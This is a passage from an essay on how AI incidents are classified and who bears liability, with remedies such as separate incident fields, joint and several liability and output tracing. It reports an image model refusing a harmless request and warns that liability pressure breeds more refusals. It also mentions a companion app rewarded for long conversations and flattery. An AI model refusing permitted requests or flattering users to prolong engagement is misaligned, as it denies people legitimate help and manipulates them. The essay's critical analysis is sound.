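Calling every harm a design fault would also be a mistake. When state-sponsored hackers use a chatbot for phishing, somebody needs to find the hackers, close their accounts and warn their targets. An investigator who records only that the model wrote emails too readily may never look for the hackers. Even if the developer improved the model, they could move to another one.

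Developers that expect to be held liable for everything their users do will probably also refuse more requests. Some early filters already blocked harmless ones. Anderljung and Hazell report that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused a request for an image of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. While that refusal did little damage, refusing to discuss suicide at all could do a great deal.

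American controls on opioids show how precautions against misuse can harm honest people. Hoffmann describes NarxCare, a tool that gives doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids or overdosing. The company that provides it says the score should inform decisions, not determine them. But many states require doctors to consult the tool before prescribing, and in some states the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who feared losing their licences therefore relied heavily on the scores and prescribed less, even to patients in legitimate need, which left some people with chronic pain in more pain.

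Doctors who were held responsible could pass the cost on to their patients, and developers can do the same to their users. This is a reason to hold developers responsible for particular failures, such as rewarding flattery or ignoring known danger signs, rather than for every bad outcome.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop using one word for several facts. An incident database could record intent, breach of terms, departure from purpose and foreseeability in separate fields. Krueger similarly asks people in the argument over "accident" and "misuse" to say exactly what they are talking about.

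Aviation has a precedent. Elish cites Jerome Lederer, a leading accident investigator, who objected in 1974 that "pilot error" didn't explain why an accident had happened. He wanted separate categories for errors induced by the aircraft's design, errors due to ignorance, and deliberate departures from good practice.

The entry for the man with the companion app would list roughly these facts: no intent to harm, a breach of the terms, a use outside the declared purpose but in line with the training, and a foreseeable result. A company could still quote the breach, but readers would see the other three facts beside it. The main difficulty is establishing such facts, so coders would need the option to answer "unknown". Hoffmann wants governments to require incident reports with detailed information about the system involved, which would fill some of these gaps.

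To compensate victims, which better records can't do, Nguyen and colleagues suggest a limited use of "joint and several liability", under which a victim can collect the full amount they are owed from any one of the parties at fault. Suppose a voice-cloning scam costs a woman $100,000, and a jury finds the scammer 80% at fault, the company that deployed the tool 15%, and the woman 5%. If each party pays only its own share and the scammer has vanished, she gets $15,000. Under joint and several liability, she could collect $95,000 from the company. That is harsh on a company with 15% of the fault, but Nguyen and colleagues would apply the rule only to those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care.

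A cap on the victim's loss, like the $50 limit for credit cards, would be simpler still. It suits fraud, where a company can refund the lost money, but it would do little for a woman whose colleagues have seen a fake nude picture of her.

Developers can also make it easier to find the people who actually misuse their products. Anderljung and Hazell suggest marking or logging a model's outputs so that investigators can trace them, and looking for users who repeatedly produce suspicious material instead of judging each request alone. These measures barely affect what honest users can do, though logs raise privacy concerns and paraphrasing a marked text with another program can remove the mark.

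Neither tracing nor joint liability would help the man with the companion app, because there is no attacker to find and no missing defendant whose share he needs to recover. He would gain more from a rule requiring the company to test, before each update, whether its reward for long conversations was making people like him worse.
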